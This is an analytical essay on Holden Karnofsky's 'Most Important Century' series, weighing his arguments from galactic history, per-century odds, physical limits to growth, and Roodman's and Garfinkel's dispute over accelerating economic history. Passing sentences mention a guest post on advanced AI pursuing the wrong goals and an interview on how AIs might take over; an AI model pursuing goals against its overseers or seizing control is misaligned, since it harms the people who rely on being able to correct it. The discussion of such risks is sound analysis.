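# Holden Karnofsky's use of accelerating economic history in the "Most Important Century" series

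## What Karnofsky claims about this century, and whether it is too strange to believe

Holden Karnofsky published the "Most Important Century" series on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. He argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, most likely because advanced AI would speed up science and the economy so much that people would soon live in a deeply unfamiliar world. Part of his case comes from economic history. He says growth has sped up over thousands of years and today's rate cannot last. Growth once accelerated through a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas and more ideas supported more people, and he thinks AI could restore that loop.

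Three claims here are easy to confuse: that our era is unusual, that current growth must end, and that an economic explosion could come this century. Someone can accept the first two without expecting an explosion, because growth could also end in stagnation or collapse.

In the roadmap that opens *The Most Important Century*, Cold Takes' collected edition of the series, Karnofsky describes the "most important" century as one in which new technology ends the time when "humans as we know them" are the main force in world events. Whatever takes over then builds stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He says this could go many different ways and that people alive now could affect which, but he does not say that it would be good.

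The series opens with a post on the history of the galaxy, which contains no economics. "The Duplicator" then argues that output would explode if people could copy minds. The posts on "digital people", Karnofsky's term for computer simulations of people that can be copied and run at different speeds, develop that idea. "The Duplicator" also discusses the record of past growth, which becomes the main subject of "This Can't Go On", where he argues that today's pace cannot last. The next post introduces PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology, so the explosion in output no longer depends on copying anyone's brain. A guest post then covers why such AI might pursue the wrong goals, and four posts discuss when it might arrive. The first of these four uses economic history as a reason not to dismiss early dates. The last two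 posts are about what to do. In an appendix, Karnofsky considers how the argument would change if the usual picture of long-run growth were wrong.

When he wrote the series, Karnofsky was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the two reports behind his economic argument both came from there. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* extrapolates the long-run growth trend, and Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* weighs the economic models. Karnofsky discloses the connection in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Outside experts reviewed most of the key reports he cites, but agreement among Karnofsky, Roodman and Davidson should not count as three independent opinions.

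Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. Harvard's profile page *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as a member of technical staff who works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. He led the development of the policy's third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "not exactly a neutral party" on the merits of Anthropic.

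### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It has grown at a few percent a year for roughly two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks PASTA could raise that rate to 100% or more. At low growth rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the annual growth rate as a fraction. It gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years at 30% growth and one year at 100%.

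Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. In accelerating growth the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, and the doublings come faster and faster. Here are two invented economies that both start at size 1:

| Size of the economy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year reached, exponential growth | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 |
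| Year reached, accelerating growth | 32 | 48 | 56 | 60 | 62 |

Both economies take 32 years to double the first time, an average of a little over 2% growth a year, so someone who checked only in year 0 and year 32 could not tell them apart. After that, each doubling of the accelerating economy takes half as long as the one before. This happens when the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth (some authors use the term for any accelerating growth). The fifth doubling takes two years, an average of 41% a year, which is above the 30% threshold Davidson uses to define explosive growth. The formula gives an infinite economy by year 64, so it must fail before then.

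An explosion in economic growth would break with the past if growth has been fundamentally exponential. But if growth has been accelerating over the long run, the steady growth of the last two centuries is the exception, and an explosion would be a return to the earlier pattern.

### The argument from the galaxy

Karnofsky says that for years his main reason for doubting the thesis was how "wild" it sounded, and he addresses that first. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he draws a timeline of the Milky Way, from the first stretches without life to a future in which a civilization from Earth has settled the whole galaxy. He allows about 1.4 billion years for the settling, which is the distance to the galaxy's outer edge divided by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he expects the real figure to be far lower. If a productivity explosion this century started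 that expansion, people alive today would be at the very start of the comparatively short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated.

That sounds like delusion, as he admits. So he asks what a sober person could believe instead.

One option is the "conservative" view, on which all this will happen but much later. It might take 500 years, about the time since the Scientific Revolution began. If progress stalls and civilizations fall and rise again, it might take 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed so far. But on a chart that covers billions of years, even 100,000 years is less than a pixel wide, so on this view we still live at an astonishing moment.

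The other option is the "skeptical" view, that expansion through the galaxy will never happen. Perhaps settling other planets is impossible in practice, or nobody will want to, or humanity will destroy itself first. Extinction caused by AI would not obviously count, because the AI could do the expanding. Perhaps aliens will get there before us, or are already here and hiding. Karnofsky gives these outcomes together more than a 50% chance, which readers of the post's title may not expect. He finds it wild to be nearly certain that expansion will never happen, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over very long periods.

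The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in a galaxy with so many stars, underlies both halves of the argument. Karnofsky says our situation would not be wild if we lived in a crowded galaxy, with settled planets all around, or if space travel and computers looked forever out of reach. Instead, expansion looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He favors the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that the hardest steps toward a galactic civilization are already behind us. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever stopped those species will stop us too.

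I think the argument works against someone who rejects the thesis only because it makes our time special. It is much weaker against someone who can give reasons for putting the chance of galactic expansion at, say, 5%, since calling every view wild does not make every view equally likely. The argument draws on cosmic history and uses no economic data. It supports at most a special era and cannot pick out a century, because Karnofsky's reply to the conservative depends on a chart too coarse to show 100,000 years, or a thousand centuries.

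### The odds against any one century

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In 2021 he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a galactic civilization lasting billions of years. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a one-third chance that humans lose their leading role and about a one-sixth chance of the whole sequence. These results roughly match the 15–30% chance he gives that this is the most important century in one sense or another.

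Those dates came mainly from the "biological anchors" method, not from economic history. The method estimates when someone could afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain. Karnofsky's summary table on Cold Takes lists the method's results as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

All these figures are from 2021. His later remarks are more about speed than dates. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a very fast transition was plausible and that the moment might resemble early January in the COVID pandemic. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that AI able to do roughly everything humans do to advance science could be 30 years away or only a few. In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he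 gave even odds that, once AI systems matched human researchers at AI research, the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much AI progress as the previous several years. He gave no new probabilities for 2036, 2060 or 2100 in any of these remarks.

One objection is that this century is unlikely to be the most important, since there are a great many centuries and only one can be. The philosopher William MacAskill argues along these lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, and Karnofsky says this is close to what was once his own biggest hesitation.

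He starts from the estimate that humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. The chance that a given century is the most important, before looking at any evidence, is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky talks of civilization lasting billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which pushes the chance below 1 in 10 million.

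Karnofsky replies by narrowing the set of centuries to consider. If our descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we are among the earliest people who will ever live, and the early centuries are the ones in which a galactic civilization could start. Most past centuries were not serious candidates, because populations were tiny and technology hardly compounded until about 10,000 years ago. He finds it reasonable to expect a galactic civilization to start within 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within 100 centuries. Either estimate gives each century a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

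| Starting assumption | Chance for a given century | Shortfall against 15–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization lasts billions of years | below 1 in 10 million | more than 1.5 million times |
| 5 million years of past, equal future | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000–30,000 times |
| 50,000 years of past, equal future | 1 in 1,000 | 150–300 times |
| 10% chance of launch within 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 150–300 times |

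Karnofsky rounds the remaining gap to a factor of about 100 and accepts that he still carries a burden of proof. His reply leaves him no better off than the most generous version of the objection did, but it does give him a reason to reject the 1-in-10-million figure. That reason seems sound to me, because a long future is what makes the launch date matter. The 10% is less well supported, since he offers it as reasonable without deriving it. Someone who said 1% would get 1 in 10,000 per century and a gap ten times as wide.

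The odds also depend on whether one counts centuries or people. Karnofsky notes that MacAskill's version emphasizes the odds of being among the most important people. Counting people makes living now more likely relative to the past, since recent centuries hold far more people than prehistoric ones did, but less likely relative to the future, because a settled galaxy would hold vastly more people than Earth ever has.

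In another Open Philanthropy report, Davidson takes a very different approach and sets aside nearly everything specific about AI. He treats the question like estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. The field of AI dates from 1956, so the coming decades will account for a large share of all the effort ever made to build human-level AI. Success in those decades is therefore more likely than it would be if people had already tried and failed for thousands of years. Davidson's best guess at the probability of human-level AI is 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35% for 2100.

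Karnofsky's two-thirds probability by 2100 is about three times that 20%. Applying his two even chances to the 20% gives a 5–10% probability that this is the most important century, which is no longer far from 15–30%. But this calculation assumes that the two even chances are right. A skeptic can accept that AI will arrive this century and still doubt that it will settle the fate of the galaxy, and the low starting odds count most against that second claim.

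Karnofsky also objects more generally to arguments of this kind. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This objection is fair against someone who refuses to look at evidence, but weaker against someone who only starts with a low probability. Until there is evidence to consider, a rule that misleads people in only one century is a good rule.

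Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% would take strong evidence, roughly 175 to 430 times more likely to turn up if this is the century than if it is not. Karnofsky points to economic facts, including that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that today's growth rate cannot continue for more than another 80 centuries or so. He does not say how far these facts raise the probability, and much of this would be equally true of the 20th or 22nd century. If the launch were certain to fall within those 80 centuries, which is more than he claims, and equally likely in each, the chance for this century would be 1 in 80. That is still 12 to 24 times too low, so reaching 15–30% also requires some reason to expect the launch soon.

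## The argument that today's growth rate cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky compares two charts of economic history that use the same data but cover different periods. The first starts in about 1950 and has a logarithmic scale, on which growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. The line is nearly straight, and it is easy to imagine it continuing forever. He calls this picture "Business As Usual". The second chart starts in about 5000 BC. Its line is jagged, gets steeper and steeper, and ends almost vertical, with several dotted lines leading from there to very different futures.

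On the long chart, today's growth rate looks like a recent development. The chart is not enough to predict future growth, and Karnofsky says he drew the dotted lines only roughly, for visual effect.

Karnofsky expects a chart of science and technology would look similar. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* begins in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages, about 85%, cover the years after 1500. He also cites a dataset of historical figures that starts in 800 BC and has over ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before. He admits that reference works may favor the recent past but trusts the overall impression, partly because economic growth follows a similar pattern.

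Both sources probably share that bias, so the second adds little to the first. Later centuries also had far more people to discover things. One reader of the post estimated that most of the years humans have ever lived fall after about 1300, so discoveries look less bunched when counted per year of human life. A page count that combines five centuries cannot show whether science has sped up or slowed down in the last fifty years.

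### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky adapts his main calculation from *Limits to growth*, a 2009 post on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson started with a world economy that doubles about every 15 years. Over 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200, according to the passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so if the economy starts with ten billion people, each atom would then have to support as much economic activity as 10^140 people do today.

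Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year, his guess for countries that are already rich. The world as a whole grows faster because poor countries are catching up. After 8,200 years at 2%, the economy would be about 3×10^70 times its present size. He calculates that the Milky Way has about 5.4×10^69 atoms, using a high estimate of its mass and treating every atom as hydrogen, the lightest kind. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

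He also assumes that people could use the whole galaxy by then, although even at the speed of light they would have traveled only 8,200 light-years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

The growth rate changes the date but not the conclusion. An economy reaches 3×10^70 times its starting size after about 234 doublings, however long each one takes:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Years until the economy is 3×10^70 times as big |
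|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 16,300 |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,200 |
| 3% | 23 years | 5,500 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 620 |
| 100% | 1 year | 234 |
| about 410,000% | 1 month | 19.5 |

The number of atoms matters even less. Ten times as many would buy only another 116 years of growth at 2%.

### The energy version

The limits come sooner for energy. Karnofsky cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold each century. Within 1,400 years, people would need the sun's entire output. The galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would allow eleven more tenfold increases, so people would need the whole galaxy's output about 2,500 years from now. This assumes that the average star produces as much energy as the sun, and Karnofsky says he does not know whether it does. According to UC San Diego Today, Murphy meant only to show that growth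 like that of the past cannot continue indefinitely.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give a newer version of this argument in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate the time to each limit as *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate of energy demand and *k* depends mostly on how far demand is below the limit. World energy use grew by 2.14% a year from 1964 to 2024. Earth intercepts about 8,600 times as much solar energy as people now use, so *k* for this limit is ln 8,600, or about 9.1. At 2.14% growth, demand would equal all of that sunlight in a little over 420 years.

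At 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, it would take only about 60 years. But AI used just 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith get the 60-year figure by assuming that all energy demand grows as fast as AI's has, and they give no strong reason to expect such growth for so long.

The economy could keep growing after energy use reaches its limit. Murphy argues that it could not, because energy cannot become an arbitrarily small part of the economy. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, Hanson agrees that growth must end but rejects this argument. He uses a standard formula for how well off people are, *U* = *E*^*a* × *N*^(1−*a*), where *E* is energy, *N* is everything else, and *a* is energy's share of spending. Murphy puts that share at roughly 10%, and at that value, doubling everything else while energy stays fixed still raises *U* by 87%. If Hanson's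 formula is right, an energy limit slows growth without ending it, and the 2,500-year figure applies only to energy use.

### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky infers from the atom calculation that this will probably be at least one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If the economy can grow only by a further factor of 3×10^70, at most 82 future centuries can match today's rate, because the economy grows about sevenfold in each. More such centuries would be possible if output also shrank a great deal. A collapse that cut the economy to a seventh of its size would allow one more century of 2% growth, and a civilization that repeatedly collapsed and recovered could have any number of them. Karnofsky acknowledges this in a footnote, and one of the dotted lines on his long chart zigzags to show such a future.

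He names three ways today's growth could end, though he allows that something else might happen:

- **Stagnation.** Growth slows until the economy stops getting bigger, and people are left to argue over how to divide what there is.
- **Explosion.** Growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, month or even hour, perhaps because of digital people or advanced AI.
- **Collapse.** A catastrophe such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys so much that growth never returns to today's level. Human extinction is the extreme case.

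Explosive growth would also be temporary. Karnofsky says an economy that doubled every year would reach the atom limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. Both figures overstate how long such growth could last, since nobody could cross the galaxy in that time. Hanson estimates that the solar system has roughly 10^57 atoms. The economy would reach the size of one of today's world economies for each of those atoms after 189 doublings, which would take 189 years at one doubling a year and less than 16 years at one a month.

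Karnofsky doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the chart of long-run economic history shows growth accelerating, and David Roodman's extrapolation of it implies explosive growth this century. He doesn't object to some people planning for steady growth, but he does object to almost everyone doing so, like passengers on a plane speeding down a runway who discuss only their seatbelts.

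### Value is not matter

Many people object to dividing the economy by the number of atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson on Econlib in 2009 that "Economics is about value, not matter." He saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not continue forever in simulations if people came to accept virtual goods in place of real ones. Hanson answered with his count of atoms. In a second Econlib post, Caplan asked him to imagine a universe that contained only one person and an excellent virtual reality machine, in which anything the person thought of would happen. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

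Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley make the point without referring to virtual reality, writing that there are "virtually infinite ways to arrange those atoms". C4SS's *Misunderstanding "Infinite Growth"* quotes this passage but disagrees, arguing that better technology makes things cheaper and so tends to lower GDP. This seems wrong for the inflation-adjusted figures Karnofsky uses, because they count lower prices as more output for the same money.

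One reader of Karnofsky's post noted that replacing an algorithm with a better one can create value while using fewer atoms. Another divided Jeff Bezos's $200 billion fortune by his 78 organs, got about $3 billion per organ, and asked at what figure this would become implausible. Karnofsky agreed in the comments that the comparison with atoms was an aid to intuition, not an airtight argument.

The critics are right that no law of physics fixes how much value an atom can support. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, accept that people can keep rearranging matter into better forms, but they still expect exponential growth to end. Because nothing travels faster than light, the amount of matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth.

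In one example, the entire mass of the galaxy is turned into people, each of whom produces $1 million of value a year for 100,000 years. The total is equivalent to an annual return of only 0.08% on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would rise only to 0.3%.

But the cube settles the question only if there is a ceiling on the value of a given amount of matter, which Caplan denies. Sandberg and Manheim argue that one must exist, since finite brains can make only finitely many distinctions, but it could be extremely high. They calculate that the matter and space within reach over 100,000 years could store a number with 3×10^133 digits. An economy growing at 2% would need more than 10^135 years to expand by a factor of that number. They doubt that storing huge numbers counts as value, but that is a judgment about value, so the 8,200-year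 figure does not follow from physics alone.

### The perfect year

Karnofsky made that judgment explicit later in August 2021, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He says he can conceive of one way to beat the limit, which is for someone to discover an experience with a market value of $10^85, about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. Only one person would need to have it. But a person who valued it that much more than their own life, and who did not mind risk, would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took that gamble, they would probably all die.

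He then assumes, more generously, that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. He calculates that 2% growth would take 9,150 years to reach the value of every atom in the galaxy being a person having a perfect year. (He uses about 3×10^8 seconds in a year instead of about 3×10^7, but correcting this shortens the time by only about 116 years.) After another 1,200 years of 2% growth, each atom would have to support someone whose year was about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

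Hanson uses a similar test for virtual reality. If designs improved by 4% a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. Someone who valued the later design a billion times as much would give up half the value of the present one for a one-in-two-billion chance of getting it. Hanson thinks humans are nothing like this, and expects strongly diminishing returns to better designs, as to everything else.

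Karnofsky concedes that his argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that 10,000 years of 2% growth is possible in theory. He also assumes that growth is "really real", meaning that each year brings 2% more of whatever makes today's output valuable. The argument does not apply if GDP figures keep rising after life stops improving.

The perfect year example still seriously weakens Caplan's objection. A critic can reply that future minds will be able to value things far more than we can, and perhaps they will. Karnofsky expects that anyone who understood value well enough to build such minds would soon arrange matter in nearly the best possible way, so growth would come in a burst rather than at 2% a year for millennia. That is speculation, but even if he is wrong about the burst, a galaxy of re-engineered minds would be very different from the ordinary future that made steady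 growth seem like a safe assumption.

### A limit thousands of years away

Karnofsky says a common reaction to the claim that growth must end within 10,000 years is "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that he is looking at events on a scale of billions of years, as in his argument from the galaxy. On that scale, fast growth, now two centuries old, has only just begun. He expects far more people to live in the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, so he wants to know whether anything done now could affect them, for example by preventing extinction. He also thinks we trust the familiar too much, since cars, cranes and planes seem normal to us even though only people of the last hundred years or so have had anything like them.

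This is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law of nature, but it does not answer the objection. By Karnofsky's own figures, an economy growing at 2% a year would not reach the atom limit until about the year 10,200, so everyone alive today could live out their lives under business as usual.

Physical limits are also too distant to be a good argument against an explosion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against one, judges them "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth this century for this reason. The distance is clearest for the limit on atoms, but the same point applies to energy. If energy use rose in step with output, then after about 35 years of 30% annual growth the economy would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But it would by then be more than 8,000 times its present size, so an explosion would have happened before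 the limit stopped it.

The arithmetic also doesn't show which of the three futures is most likely. Karnofsky takes an explosion seriously because the long-run chart curves upward, so his case for it depends heavily on whether growth really has been accelerating for thousands of years.

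## Does economic history show steady acceleration?

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) illustrates the acceleration with the dates when the world economy's annual growth rate first passed three thresholds: 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so extrapolating the pattern gives 30% annual growth within a few decades.

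Everyone in this debate accepts that growth is far faster now than in ancient times, but they disagree about how it got faster. If the growth rate rose steadily with the size of the economy, forecasters can project that relationship forward. If it jumped once or twice, for reasons peculiar to farming and industry, there may be no such relationship to project.

### Roodman's data and equation

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fits a single equation to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He sets out the mathematics in a companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

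Nobody measured GWP in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman multiplies an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. For that year he uses 4 million people and $400 each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who implied that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

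Maddison's income estimates begin in the year 1, and Roodman fills many of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption probably gives the wrong direction for the Black Death, since historians think European incomes rose after the plague. In Roodman's series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. His error margins, taken from a dataset built for climate modeling, are 1% either way for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The oldest figures get about a third as much weight as modern ones.

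Leaving out a small term for depreciation, his equation is:

growth rate = *s* × GWP^*B* + random shocks

Here *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. A *B* of 0 gives exponential growth, and a *B* of 1 gives strictly hyperbolic growth. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

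Any value of *B* above 0 leads to infinite output in finite time. Each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, which shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. Counting from 2000, the infinite series of doublings would take 19 / (1 − 0.683), or about 60 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. (This is an illustration, not Roodman's estimate.) If *B* were only 0.1, the series would take about 284 years.

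The random shocks stand for events like plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories, and actual GWP mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He hoped the shocks would make infinite GWP possible but not inevitable. But when the model starts from 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it is 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

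Other choices of data give somewhat different results:

| Data | *B* | Median year of infinite GWP |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early figures raised by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Same as preferred, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
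| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* analyzes a different GWP series, compiled by the economist Brad DeLong, and implies a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75. This is only weak confirmation, because DeLong also started from Maddison's estimates.

### Infinity and 30% growth are different dates

Davidson also used Roodman's model to estimate when annual growth would first exceed 30%. The median estimate was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky writes that Roodman's projection implies explosive growth "by 2043-2065", which matches the median and the top of Davidson's range. Read that way, the phrase means a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2065. Readers could easily mistake it for the full 80% range, which starts nine years earlier.

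The range for 30% growth runs to 2065, while Roodman's range for infinity, which must come later, ends in 2063. The two are consistent because his 16 years measure his uncertainty about the median date, not the spread of possible dates.

Roodman takes the infinite output in his projection as a sign that his equation stops working at some point, and that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In a related simulation where growth used up natural resources, output shot up and then fell to almost nothing. His extrapolation, if taken seriously, therefore suggests that the economy could collapse as well as grow explosively.

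An earlier projection of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Roodman thinks they were joking. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after publication, and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

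### Where the model fails

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths that started from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. All four figures since 1990 have been surprisingly low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

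The model predicts much faster growth than the world has recently had. Without the shocks, the equation makes the growth rate equal to 1 / (*B* × years left until infinity). In 2019, with 28 years left, that is about 6.5%, but GWP had grown by an average of only 3.7% a year since 2000. The model uses the size of the economy and doesn't separately account for its recent growth rate. As a result, adding 19 years of data after 2000 moved the median forecast date 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047.

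### Garfinkel's critique

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examines whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He finds very little evidence that it did.

Much of Garfinkel's case is about the quality of the data. The economist Michael Kremer made the classic argument for steady acceleration in 1993. He took his population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE from an atlas, and as far as Garfinkel can tell, they go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same atlas for this period.

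Garfinkel also argues that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution would fit the data at least as well. If an economy had no growth before 1700 and grew by a steady 2% a year afterwards, fitting Roodman's type of equation to its whole history would give a *B* above 0, although growth changed only once. This is a serious problem for the argument from Roodman's good fit. The stability of his dates under different early figures doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection, because slow ancient growth followed by fast modern growth will produce a positive *B* whether the early figures are raised or lowered.

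One has to look at growth before industry to tell the two stories apart. Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1, the value Kremer found for the whole record, but includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above 0 for most of the period, but this depended on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, he could not detect acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

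He also favors a one-off change because, he says, most prominent economic historians do, and because the Industrial Revolution was strikingly local. If larger populations produce faster progress, it is strange that the breakthrough came in Britain when China had roughly 30 times as many people.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but he thought that discarding them mostly returns us to our earlier beliefs. He considered continuous acceleration the simpler starting assumption. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better, but he said it fits the data after 1500 terribly.

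In his most concrete argument, he projects the growth rate backwards. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Starting from Roodman's 4 million people, that would give 52 billion people by the year 0. Even very bad data are enough to rule that out, so growth must have been slower before the year 0 than after it.

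But Christiano himself points out that the result depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100 for the earlier period, or 400 million people in the year 0, which is high but not absurd. The calculation also doesn't count against every version of Garfinkel's view. He doubts that growth in the farming era was a clean exponential, and thinks it may have been irregular surges and declines beneath a rough ceiling.

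Roodman replied that Garfinkel should have tested whether *B* is above 0, rather than whether it equals 1. Any positive value leads to infinity, so rejecting a value of 1 leaves that possibility open. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. It is a good one, but it doesn't show that acceleration was steady, because Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 also includes 0. The top of that range comes close to Roodman's 0.55. The early data are too poor to settle the matter either way, and Garfinkel describes the situation as "significant ignorance".

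By the end, the two sides were closer than the title of Garfinkel's post suggests. Roodman allowed that growth may speed up in episodes and gave significant probability to those episodes being over. Christiano summed up what he takes from history as "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel said that someone sure that growth had jumped twice should still put the odds of another jump above 50%, though he set no deadline.

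### Karnofsky's fallback

Karnofsky responds in *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes appendix to the series. He thinks the record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with steady acceleration, but he is far from confident, so he asks what would follow if better data ruled it out. The main alternative is that history consists of growth modes, long periods each with its own typical growth rate. In that case, he says, growth could jump to a faster mode again.

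Karnofsky relies on Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes the last two million years as three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. In the 2000 version, which Karnofsky quotes, Hanson projects the pattern forward and finds that the world economy could enter a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of two weeks or less. Even if output in the new mode doubled only every two years, and the mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in forty years. Karnofsky concludes that on this view his claims would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be "some amount weaker".

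This works as a reply to anyone who thinks that jumps rule out an explosion. As Davidson says, a person who accepts past jumps but rejects future ones has to explain why they should stop. It is much weaker as a forecast, because Hanson's projection holds only if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, and there have been just two. Roodman adds that Hanson's model has no theory of how the state of the economy brings on the next mode.

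The estimated chance of another transition this century depends heavily on how one counts the past two. Two transitions in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which gives roughly a little over a 1% chance of another between 2020 and 2100. Counting by growth instead of time, GWP has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, or 7.75 doublings per transition. At 3% annual growth it would double another 3.4 times by 2100, which raises the chance to about 35%. Christiano prefers something like the second method, which suits a world where everything now happens faster. But the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 25, and there have been too few transitions to test which method is better. "Some amount weaker" therefore understates the weakness of the fallback argument, which keeps an explosion possible but can't reliably date it.

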